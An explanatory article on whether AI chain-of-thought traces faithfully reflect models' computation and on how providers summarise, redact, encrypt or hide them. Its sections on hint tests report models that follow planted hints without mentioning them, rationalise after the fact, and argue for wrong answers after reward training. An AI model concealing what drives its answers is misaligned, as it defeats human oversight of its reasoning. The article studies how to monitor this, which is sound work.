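# Faithfulness and visibility of AI chain-of-thought reasoning when it is summarised, redacted or hidden

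## What a reasoning trace is and how it is edited before display

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. On an arithmetic problem, it looks like written working. On a long programming task, it can fill pages with plans, false starts and checks. Researchers first elicited this text because it made answers more accurate. It later proved useful as evidence of what a model is doing, because people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, calls this way of monitoring models a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

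A reasoning trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Readers may also never see the original trace, because most commercial providers now show a summary, an edited version or nothing.

### How a language model writes, and why steps help

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around the model picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write this as a recursion. Let $p_\theta(u \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to token $u$ after the sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If the software always takes the most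 probable token, then

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{u}\; p_\theta(u \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

and the same formula, with $x_{n+1}$ added to the input, gives $x_{n+2}$. (Many systems draw at random from the distribution instead.) The formula treats reasoning and answer alike. A chain of thought is a run of tokens that happens to come before the answer, and every one of them becomes input for everything the model writes afterwards.

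This feedback is the main reason that intermediate steps help. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is a stack of layers, and producing one token takes one pass through the stack. The number of layers is fixed in advance, so the number of consecutive operations behind any single token is limited, however hard the question. Writing down an intermediate result and reading it back gives the model another pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, meaning a memory that the network carries from one step to the next.

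Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision, if it answers at once, can solve only problems in the class $AC^0$, which are those that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. Given $T$ intermediate steps, and internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, such a network can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the network is still limited to $AC^0$. The team also trained transformers on tasks such as composing a series of permutations, where each stage needs the result of the one before. Networks that used intermediate steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold, while those that didn't needed great depth or failed altogether.

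These theorems concern what a network could compute with suitable parameters. They do not require the intermediate tokens to read as an English account of the computation, and the experimental evidence on that point is mixed. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each question, eight for most of the arithmetic tests. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples that gave only answers, but after examples that spelled out the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models but did not help small ones.

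Wei and colleagues also tried two variants to find the cause. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra tokens without content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither variant did better than answering directly, so in those models the improvement came from the content of the steps, written before the answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), however, suitably trained transformers solved certain parallelisable problems better with meaningless filler tokens than without them. The results are compatible, since Wei and colleagues prompted models that had never learned to use dots. But the later work shows that intermediate tokens can support a computation unrelated to their wording.

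A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, so users do not need to supply worked examples. The usual method is reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the results, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, reports that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. Accuracy for o1 rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning on each question. OpenAI's current developer guide puts the length of the chain of thought at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response.

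### Four layers and two gaps

An invented example helps to distinguish several things that people call a model's "thinking". A loan officer asks a model whether to approve an application. The bank caps repayments at 36 per cent of income, but its rules leave open whether overtime counts. The file also contains a note from the branch manager asking for approval. The model recommends approval, but without the note it would have excluded the overtime and recommended refusal.

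The *computation* is the arithmetic inside the network. In this example, it is whatever sequence of multiplications and additions lets the note raise the probability of tokens that lead to approval. It consists of a vast quantity of numbers that no one can simply read.

The *raw trace* is the chain of thought as the model generated it. Suppose a model assessing a loan application produces this one: "Repayments of 1,200 on an income of 3,000 come to 40 per cent. The limit is 36 per cent. The branch manager has left a note asking for approval. Counting 400 of overtime brings the figure to 35 per cent, so approve."

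The *displayed reasoning* is whatever version of that text reaches the officer's screen.

The *answer* is the recommendation: "Approve. Repayments take 35 per cent of income, under the limit of 36." An officer who reads only the answer has no reason to suspect that the note or the overtime influenced it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the raw trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The trace above is fairly faithful, since the note appears at the point where it decided the outcome. The model might instead have written: "Overtime has been steady for two years, so it counts as income. That gives 35 per cent, so approve." The figures would be correct and the argument reasonable, but the text would be a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification for an answer already settled by other means. Checking the reasoning for errors does not expose this, because it compares the text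 with the problem and not with the computation. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found all but two logically and mathematically sound, but the loan rationalisation would pass the same check. They noted that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, separates faithfulness from legibility, which is whether a reader can understand the text. Its researchers see no specific reason to expect either, since English may be unable to convey every nuance of a decision inside a neural network, and the words need not match the process. The gap between the words and the process may also be widening. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models better at predicting text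 after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing any of it down. They treat this as an imperfect proxy, but expect more capable models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

"Display accuracy" here means how well the displayed reasoning represents the raw trace, as there is no settled term for this. It is much easier to measure than faithfulness, at least for the provider, which can compare the two texts. Nobody has a readable transcript of the computation to compare with the trace. Customers see only the displayed version, so they are less able to judge either measure. A good result on one also doesn't make up for a bad result on the other. An accurate summary of the rationalisation about steady overtime would still mislead the loan officer, and the trace that mentions the note doesn't help if the summary omits that sentence.

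Both gaps matter for monitorability, which the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The trace is one part of that evidence. An overseer of the loan model could also compare its recommendations on files with and without such notes.

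### Kinds of edit

Providers alter or withhold the trace in several ways. For the invented loan case, with the trace that mentions the note, the results would be these:

| What the provider does | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Full display | The whole trace, including the sentence about the manager's note |
| Summary by a second model | Perhaps: "Compared repayments with income, including overtime, and found them within the limit." The note may or may not survive |
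| Removal of flagged passages | The trace with a hole where the note was, if a filter flagged that sentence; otherwise the whole trace |
| Encryption | A string of unreadable characters |
| Complete omission | The recommendation alone |

People who run a model themselves can usually see its full reasoning trace. OpenAI publishes the weights of its gpt-oss models, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the chain of thought arrives in one channel and the answer in another. OpenAI does not provide the raw chain of thought for the models it hosts.

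According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a different model from the one the customer called writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. Anthropic also states that the summary preserves the key ideas. This claim is about how accurately the summary reflects the trace, and customers cannot check it because no setting returns the raw trace.

Redaction removes only the flagged passages of a reasoning trace. When Anthropic's safety systems redact part of the reasoning, the response may include a block that is labelled as redacted and has encrypted contents. The reader can't read those contents but can tell that something is missing. A summary doesn't mark what it leaves out, so if the loan summary drops the manager's note, the sentence that remains looks complete.

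Encryption and omission usually come together. By default, Anthropic's recent models return an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends that copy back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its original text. OpenAI's interface can return encrypted reasoning for the same purpose, and includes a summary only when the request asks for one. In a long conversation, the model may be working from thousands of words that the customer has never seen. Both companies bill for the full trace regardless of how much they display, so customers know its length even when its content is hidden.

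Between actions, several recent Claude models write short progress updates for the user. When Anthropic's interface is set to return summaries, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the summarised reasoning, and the customer's software cannot tell them apart. Some of what looks like displayed reasoning is therefore a summary of text that the model wrote for the user.

All these edits happen after the model has written the trace, and they change only what the reader sees. Training can also keep the same sentence out of the raw trace. If a developer penalised the loan model for mentioning managers' notes, the model might stop mentioning them but still be influenced by them. Even displaying the full trace would then not show the sentence. OpenAI drew this distinction when it launched o1. It wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought, so it chose to hide the text from users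 and not to train it to comply with policy or please them.

Researchers also edit traces to test whether a model's answer depends on them. For example, a researcher might delete the sentence about overtime, give the shortened trace back to the loan model and see whether the recommendation changes.

### From prompting to summaries

Wei and colleagues introduced the practice of eliciting written steps by example in January 2022, when the chain of thought was ordinary output that anyone using the model could read. OpenAI began hiding the reasoning with o1, released on 12 September 2024. It withheld the raw text, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it, and showed a summary written by a model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with openly shown traces, which outside researchers, including Anthropic's, could study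 directly. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, records that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the later Claude 4 models returned a summary. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, from 2025, gives preventing misuse as the reason. By late 2026 most commercial models showed summaries, and the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI showed even the summary only on request. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* used models with full access for comparison, including a small relative of R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both have downloadable weights, so whoever runs them can read every token they generate.

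## What faithfulness means and what editing can do to it

Researchers disagree about what makes a trace faithful, partly because they use "faithful" and "necessary" in several senses. The disagreement also matters for edited reasoning, since every summary is made from a trace.

### Through the trace or around it

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines faithfulness by the route that information takes from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt $P$ affects the answer $A$ through the chain of thought $C$, written $P \to C \to A$. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also affects the answer directly, written $P \to A$. Both routes are possible in a transformer because the prompt is still part of its input when it generates the answer.

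Their definition of a faithful trace has three parts, which are sufficiency, completeness and necessity. Sufficiency means that someone who knows the trace $C$ has little uncertainty left about the answer $A$, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low. Completeness means that the prompt $P$ tells that person almost nothing more about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Necessity means that the model uses the trace, so altering the trace alters the answer. Only an experiment that edits the trace can establish necessity.

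The invented loan case shows how much depends on that last test. The trace that cites two years of steady overtime, never mentions the manager's note and ends with "approve" is sufficient, since anyone who reads it can predict the recommendation. It also meets the formal definition of completeness. Jia and colleagues describe their three properties as logically independent, but $I(P; A \mid C)$ can never exceed $H(A \mid C)$, so if a trace fixes the answer, the prompt adds no further information about it. Any trace that ends by stating its conclusion therefore comes close to passing both tests, whatever led the model to write it. The definitions work better on Jia and colleagues' own example, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the trace stays almost the same.

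In this literature, "necessary" also commonly means that the model could not have reached the answer without writing a trace. A trace can affect the answer without being necessary in this sense. For example, a model that can work out the repayment ratio without written steps may still follow a trace that someone has altered to read 45 per cent.

### The case against traces as explanations

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Most of their argument concerns whether traces are sufficient for a person to understand a model. They criticise researchers' habit of treating chains of thought as a way to interpret models. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did this. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did, as did 17 of 27 on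 autonomous systems.

On their account, a faithful trace must be sound as reasoning, causally affect the answer and disclose all the relevant causes. The soundness requirement is unusual, because if a model miscalculates, writes the miscalculation down and answers accordingly, its trace would fail even though it reflects the computation well.

Barez and colleagues' best argument comes from the design of the transformer, which processes information along many paths at once, whereas a trace is a single line of text. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall the fact, run a calculation and match the question to similar ones in parallel, but a single narrative can describe at most one of these routes. If that mismatch causes unfaithfulness, better training may not remove it. They also know of no clear evidence that larger models give more faithful explanations, as opposed to more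 plausible ones.

They support the argument with documented cases. In one, a model miscalculated the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then used 13 in a later step without mentioning the change, so the written steps could not have produced the answer. In another, researchers who examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly through a rough lookup of sums of that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits. This second case is weaker evidence about reasoning traces because the model gave its description on request, after the answer.

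The parallel paths also complicate the experiments. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace. They take this to show that the model was not relying on the step. But if the model can reach 12 by several routes, it may have relied on the written step when it was there and used another route only after it was deleted.

The argument from design shows that a trace cannot be a full account of the computation, but not whether the part that appears is accurate. Barez and colleagues say researchers should back up any reading of a trace with a causal test, such as rewording or removing a step, but they do not require a one-to-one match between text and computation. They also discuss the view that on complex tasks the trace is part of the computation, and accept that this is a reason to judge faithfulness task by task.

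### Omission and rationalisation

Much of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from hint tests, which plant a hint to an answer and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any short text about a large computation has to leave things out, and leaving out one influence does not make the rest false.

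The same loan trace about steady overtime could have come about in two ways. The note may have fixed the recommendation before the model wrote anything, in which case the sentence about overtime had no effect and deleting it would change nothing. Or the note may only have shifted what the model was likely to write. It might have raised the chance that the model mentioned overtime from 30 to 45 per cent, made the model more likely to call the overtime "steady", and made it less likely to go back and question the figure. Small shifts like these can add up over a long trace. In this second case, the recommendation does depend on the sentence about overtime. It is not a post-hoc rationalisation, because the model had not reached an answer when it wrote the sentence.

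Zaman and Srivastava separate the two with mediation analysis, a method for dividing an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. Let $x$ be a question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces that the model writes for each, and let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a trace. Averaging over questions,

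$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,].$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the question while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out of the question and swapping in the trace the model wrote under its influence. Using only traces that did not mention the hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three of their smaller models when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, so the hint influenced answers through text that never mentioned it. When the hint was in the question's metadata and gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits rationalisation better.

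They also sampled many traces for the same question, reasoning that if a model omits the hint merely because it is selective, some of the samples should include it. In one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor's hint came close to 90 per cent. For the other kinds of hint, the chance rose little with more samples in the smaller models. This is some evidence of selectivity, but it is of limited use to a reader, who has only one trace.

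The reply therefore supports treating the trace as a working part of the computation, but gives much less reason to trust it as a disclosure. The loan officer wants to know whether the manager's note mattered, and cannot learn this from either history. Nudging is limited in what it can hide, though, because an undisclosed aim can favour a sentence only if the network detects, in the few passes that produce the sentence, that the sentence serves the aim. A plan that takes many dependent steps to work out is much harder to pursue this way.

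### When a task needs written steps

That limit underlies the main argument for reading traces even though they are incomplete. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to reason in writing, which training might remove, from its need to do so. On a task with enough consecutive steps, a transformer has to use the trace as working memory. People can usually read the trace, because models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do. If a harmful plan required long reasoning, some of that reasoning would therefore appear in the trace, even if the trace omitted other things. A commenter on a forum posting of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, an Anthropic study of hint tests, argues that a model can follow an easy hint within a single pass, so failures to mention hints reveal little about tasks that need long reasoning.

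Korbak and colleagues do not claim that this guarantees detection. Some reasoning must appear, but it may not include the incriminating part. No one knows whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. OpenAI's researchers also expect models to do more without writing out their reasoning, and as that happens, fewer tasks will require them to write it.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) state the first of these limits mathematically in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. If the model needs the trace, the trace must carry information about the output. They prove that a trace must carry such information to help a monitor, but that carrying it is not enough. For example, a trace might reveal which sorting method a program will use without revealing that the program also contains special cases written to pass the tests.

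Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found failures of this kind experimentally. They were testing a 2025 claim by Emmons and colleagues that known failures came from tasks on which the model did not need a trace, and that traces become monitorable when it does. Bürger and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to diagnose one of ten thyroid conditions from patient records. They kept only cases that the model diagnosed correctly less than 1 per cent of the time when made to answer immediately. This ruled out post-hoc rationalisation, since the model had no correct answer to rationalise before it wrote.

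They then removed one item from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled a thousand or more traces with and without it. If, for example, the model is right 50 per cent of the time with the item and 40 per cent without, at least a fifth of its correct answers with the item depended on it. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers, and a field recording a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never cited either as a reason in its traces. Sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, so the model was not wrong to use it, but a doctor reading the trace would not have learned that it affected the answer.

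To test when the item influenced the answer, the team took traces written without it and found the point where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the item to the prompt at that point while keeping the trace fixed. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have acted through the trace as the model wrote it, though the trace did not acknowledge it, much as the nudging account predicts.

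Bürger and colleagues conclude that whether the model needs a trace is too coarse a question. The model may need one to convert laboratory values, for example, but take the patient's age into account separately in a single pass. Age may also bias the written reasoning throughout without ever being its subject. They expect a trace to become reliable only when the model has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on the factor that the monitor is looking for. This is still a hypothesis, although it is supported by the near-perfect detection in the experiments of Emmons and colleagues, which probably met that condition. In this narrower form, the argument from necessity covers a scheme that the model must work out at length, but not a bias that can influence reasoning about something else. The new experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so they do not show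 how often dangerous behaviour falls into either category.

### What a summary can add

Editing comes after all of this. Let $K$ be some fact about the computation, such as whether the manager's note decided the recommendation, and let $D$ be the displayed reasoning. If the summariser works from the prompt and the trace alone, then $K$ can affect $D$ only through them:

$$K \to (P, C) \to D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(K; D) \le I(K; P, C).$$

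By the data-processing inequality, processing a text cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Anyone with the prompt and the trace could run the summariser themselves, so the displayed summary cannot add to the information already available to them.

The limit applies to the prompt and the trace together. A summariser given the prompt can mention the manager's note even when the trace does not, but it has no further evidence on whether the note mattered. If a provider also gave the summariser measurements from inside the network, the inequality in this form would no longer apply. A summary can also stay within the limit and still contain false statements.

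The inequality assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. They write $\mathcal{V}$ for the set of prediction methods that an observer can actually use, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ for the uncertainty that remains when the observer uses the best of them. The usable information that a text $X$ gives about $Y$ is then

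$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

the drop in uncertainty from having the text rather than nothing. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power an eavesdropper could recover the plain text, so in the classical theory the two versions are equally informative. To any real reader the encrypted one is worth almost nothing, and decryption increases the usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this does not break the data-processing inequality, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

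Both halves of the theory apply to displayed reasoning. The encrypted blocks that customers receive are useless to them, even though they contain the whole trace. A summary can be more useful despite containing less. A loan officer with two minutes to spare will not finish a trace of 20,000 tokens, and would learn more from three sentences that mention the note. Anwar and colleagues give a bound that helps to connect the two effects. If $Y$ is a property of the output that a monitor wants to predict, reading the trace $C$ as well as the prompt $P$ improves accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y; C \mid P)}$. Replacing the trace with a summary cannot raise this limit, but it may bring a hurried reader closer to it.

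The effect of summarising a trace depends on what the summariser keeps. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, observe that training shapes a trace to help produce a good answer, so it may lack details that only a monitor needs. Summarising removes more detail, usually to give a user the gist. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring traces on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the output. Summarising can make a trace more legible but reduce its coverage.

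### How much silence tells a reader

Omissions in the trace and in the summary combine, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model gives 500 answers and a hint influences 100 of them. Suppose also that neither the traces nor the summaries mention a hint that had no influence, and that the reader checks only whether a mention appears. The raw traces mention the hint in 40 of the 100 cases, and the summariser keeps 70 per cent of those mentions, so 28 summaries mention it.

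| What the reader sees | Hint-driven answers with a visible mention | Answers without a mention | Share of those that are hint-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 of 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Summary | 28 of 100 | 472 | 15% |
| Raw trace | 40 of 100 | 460 | 13% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If $p$ is the share of answers that a hint drives and $m$ is the chance that the reader sees a mention when it does, then after seeing none the reader should put the probability of a hint-driven answer at

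$$\frac{p(1 - m)}{1 - pm}.$$

With $p = 0.2$, this gives about 13 per cent for the raw trace ($m = 0.4$) and 15 per cent for the summary ($m = 0.28$), so the absence of a mention is weak reassurance in both cases. To bring the estimate down to 1 per cent, the reader would have to see a mention in about 96 per cent of hint-driven answers.

Although the two estimates are close, summarising loses roughly a third of the information the raw trace gives about whether a hint drove an answer. A visible mention is conclusive here, and the summary removes 12 of the 40. Knowing for certain takes 0.72 bits, of which the raw trace supplies about 0.21 and the summary about 0.14.

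False mentions would be a bigger problem. If the summariser also reported a hint's influence in 5 per cent of the 400 answers that the hint had not influenced, 20 of the 48 visible mentions would be wrong, and a mention would no longer establish that the hint had influenced the answer.

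## Experiments that plant a hint in the question

The last example assumed that raw traces mention a hint in 40 per cent of the answers it causes. In hint tests, researchers try to measure that percentage in real models by planting a hint in the prompt. If a model answers B to a question, but answers C when the prompt also contains a note recommending C, the note probably caused the change.

### How the test works

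The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many traces in the kept cases mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted cues such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers. They found that the cues shifted models' answers, but the models' written explanations rarely mentioned the cues. In early 2025, the research note *Inference time compute more faithful* reported that reasoning versions of Qwen and Gemini models mentioned the cue significantly more often than ordinary versions did.

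A simple count of mentions has a flaw. Models sometimes change their answers when asked a second time, whatever the prompt contains. If an answer lands on the hinted option by luck, the trace has no influence to report. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore adjust the count. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, write the resulting score as

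$$\text{score} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{kept traces that mention the hint}}{\text{kept traces}},\; 1\right\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the estimated share of the moves that the hint caused. The estimate rests on the assumption that random changes land equally often on every option. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option, and $q$ the share on which it moves to some other option. With $n$ options, $n-2$ of them are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, so chance should account for moves to the hinted option on a share $q/(n-2)$ of the questions. That gives

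$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}.$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and the hint always points away from its first answer. With the hint, 300 answers change to the hinted option and 60 change to one of the other two. That is about 30 chance changes for each of the other two options, so about 30 of the changes to the hinted option were probably chance too. The hint then caused about 270 of the 300 changes, which makes $\alpha$ 270/300, or 0.9. If 54 of the 300 traces mention the hint, the raw rate is 18 per cent, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives a corrected score of 20 per cent.

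### What Anthropic found in 2025

Most later hint tests build on a study Anthropic published in April 2025. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 six kinds of hint, some correct and some deliberately wrong. One was a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was made-up metadata containing the answer. A third was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer and a note that the model could choose whether to use it.

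On average across hint types, Claude's traces included the hint for 25 per cent of the answers that the hint changed, and R1's did for 39 per cent. For the more troubling hints, such as the unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that included it, so a tendency towards brevity does not explain the omissions.

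Scores were also lower on harder questions. Claude's score was 44 per cent lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. R1's was 32 per cent lower.

Chance may explain part of that drop, because the correction can be too small when a hint is right. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 198 hardest GPQA questions twice, with no hint either time. Of the 52 that the model got wrong at first, it got 16 right on the second attempt. Changes like these cluster on the correct option instead of spreading evenly. If a hint had pointed to the correct option, the test would have counted all 16 as answers that the hint moved. In the example above, if 90 of the 300 moves would have happened anyway, the score should be 54 out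 of 210, or 26 per cent, not 20.

Anthropic also trained Claude in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Random changes in the model's answers cannot explain a gap that large. Instead of mentioning the hint, the model often argued for the wrong answer.

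### Results from 2026

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports 9,154 trials on 11 models, using only hints to wrong answers. In the main experiment, the hints were metadata tags and the opinion of a user described as usually correct. When the prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.7 per cent of the responses mentioned the hint. The rate was 2.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

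Mehta then asked each model whether it had noticed any hints, and 99.4 per cent of the replies were yes. The paper concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The question was still in the conversation when the model replied, so a yes shows only that it could find the hint when prompted to look. Mehta accepts that asking about hints may have inflated the figure.

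Telling models to look for hints and report them raised the rate of mentions to 100 per cent in the main experiment, and to between 85 and 90 per cent in a further one with more kinds of hint. The instruction also produced false reports. Mehta counted a reported hint in 68.2 per cent of responses to 220 questions that contained no hint. That figure may be too high, because Mehta detected mentions by matching keywords that included "hint" and "I notice", and no person checked the results. A response such as "I notice no hints" would count as a mention. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent under the instruction, and the share of trials in which models chose the hinted wrong answer rose from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. Mehta did not match the questions across the two conditions, so differences in difficulty may account for some of that change.

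*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports much more favourable results for models with downloadable weights. The study tested 12 models on 498 MMLU and GPQA questions, with six kinds of hint that all pointed to wrong answers. The five kinds that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 per cent of those cases, although the final answers mentioned hints far less often.

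The rate was 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 84.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 56.9 per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Think (a small model from the research institute AI2) and 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash. Model size explained little of the variation. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 81.0 and 56.3 per cent. Trace length did not predict the scores either. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest traces, with a median of 951 tokens, while OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest, with a median of 3,818. These comparisons are between models, so they don't contradict Anthropic's finding that a given model's unfaithful traces tend to be longer.

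A replication posted on a forum in 2026 covered thirty models, including ten Claude models, and distinguished correct hints from incorrect ones. Anthropic had stopped relying on the hint test for its newer models because, according to the documents it published with them, those models rarely followed hints. The replication found that every Claude model it tested still followed hints. The newer ones followed incorrect hints less often than the older ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them mainly when they looked like leaked grading code.

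All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint that was wrong than one that was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. The judge could read only a summary of the reasoning for many recent models, but the gap also appeared in models with open traces. Part of the gap came from questions that the models would have got right without a hint. When the replication dropped every question that a model had answered correctly in any of five attempts without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones.

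One likely reason is that a model that switches to a correct answer can usually write a sound derivation without the hint. If the hinted answer is wrong, the model has to get past objections in its own reasoning, and the hint is often the only support available. If so, hint tests may understate how often harmful influences are disclosed in traces, since many of those influences would also push a model towards answers it has trouble defending.

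### Why the figures conflict

DeepSeek R1 appears in three of these studies, and its rate ranges from 32 to 95 per cent:

| Study | Cases counted | What counts as a mention | Rate for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | All trials, whether or not the model followed the hint | A matching keyword | 32% |
| Anthropic | Answers that moved to a right or wrong hint, corrected for chance | A model judges that the trace relies on the hint | 39% |
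| Young, with one judge | Answers that moved to a wrong hint | Claude Sonnet 4 judges that the trace relies on the hint | 75% |
| Young, with search patterns | The same answers | A matching phrase | 92% |
| Young, with patterns and a panel | The same answers | A matching phrase, or a majority of three judges | 95% |

The last three rows use identical traces, so they differ only because of the scoring. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined that difference for all 12 models. Searching for 38 patterns, which match phrases such as "the professor suggested", found a mention in 74.4 per cent of the 10,276 cases. A panel of three models then judged the traces the patterns had missed, which raised the total to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide in every case whether the hint was a reason for the answer, and decided that it was in 69.7 per cent.

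These methods measure different things. A trace might note the professor's opinion, work through the problem and settle on the professor's option for reasons of its own. The search patterns count that as faithful because the words are there. A judge looking for dependence may count it as unfaithful, because the trace presents the opinion as an aside when it in fact decided the answer. The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the kind of hint:

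| Kind of hint | Search patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorised access | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Expected answer in the grading system | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |

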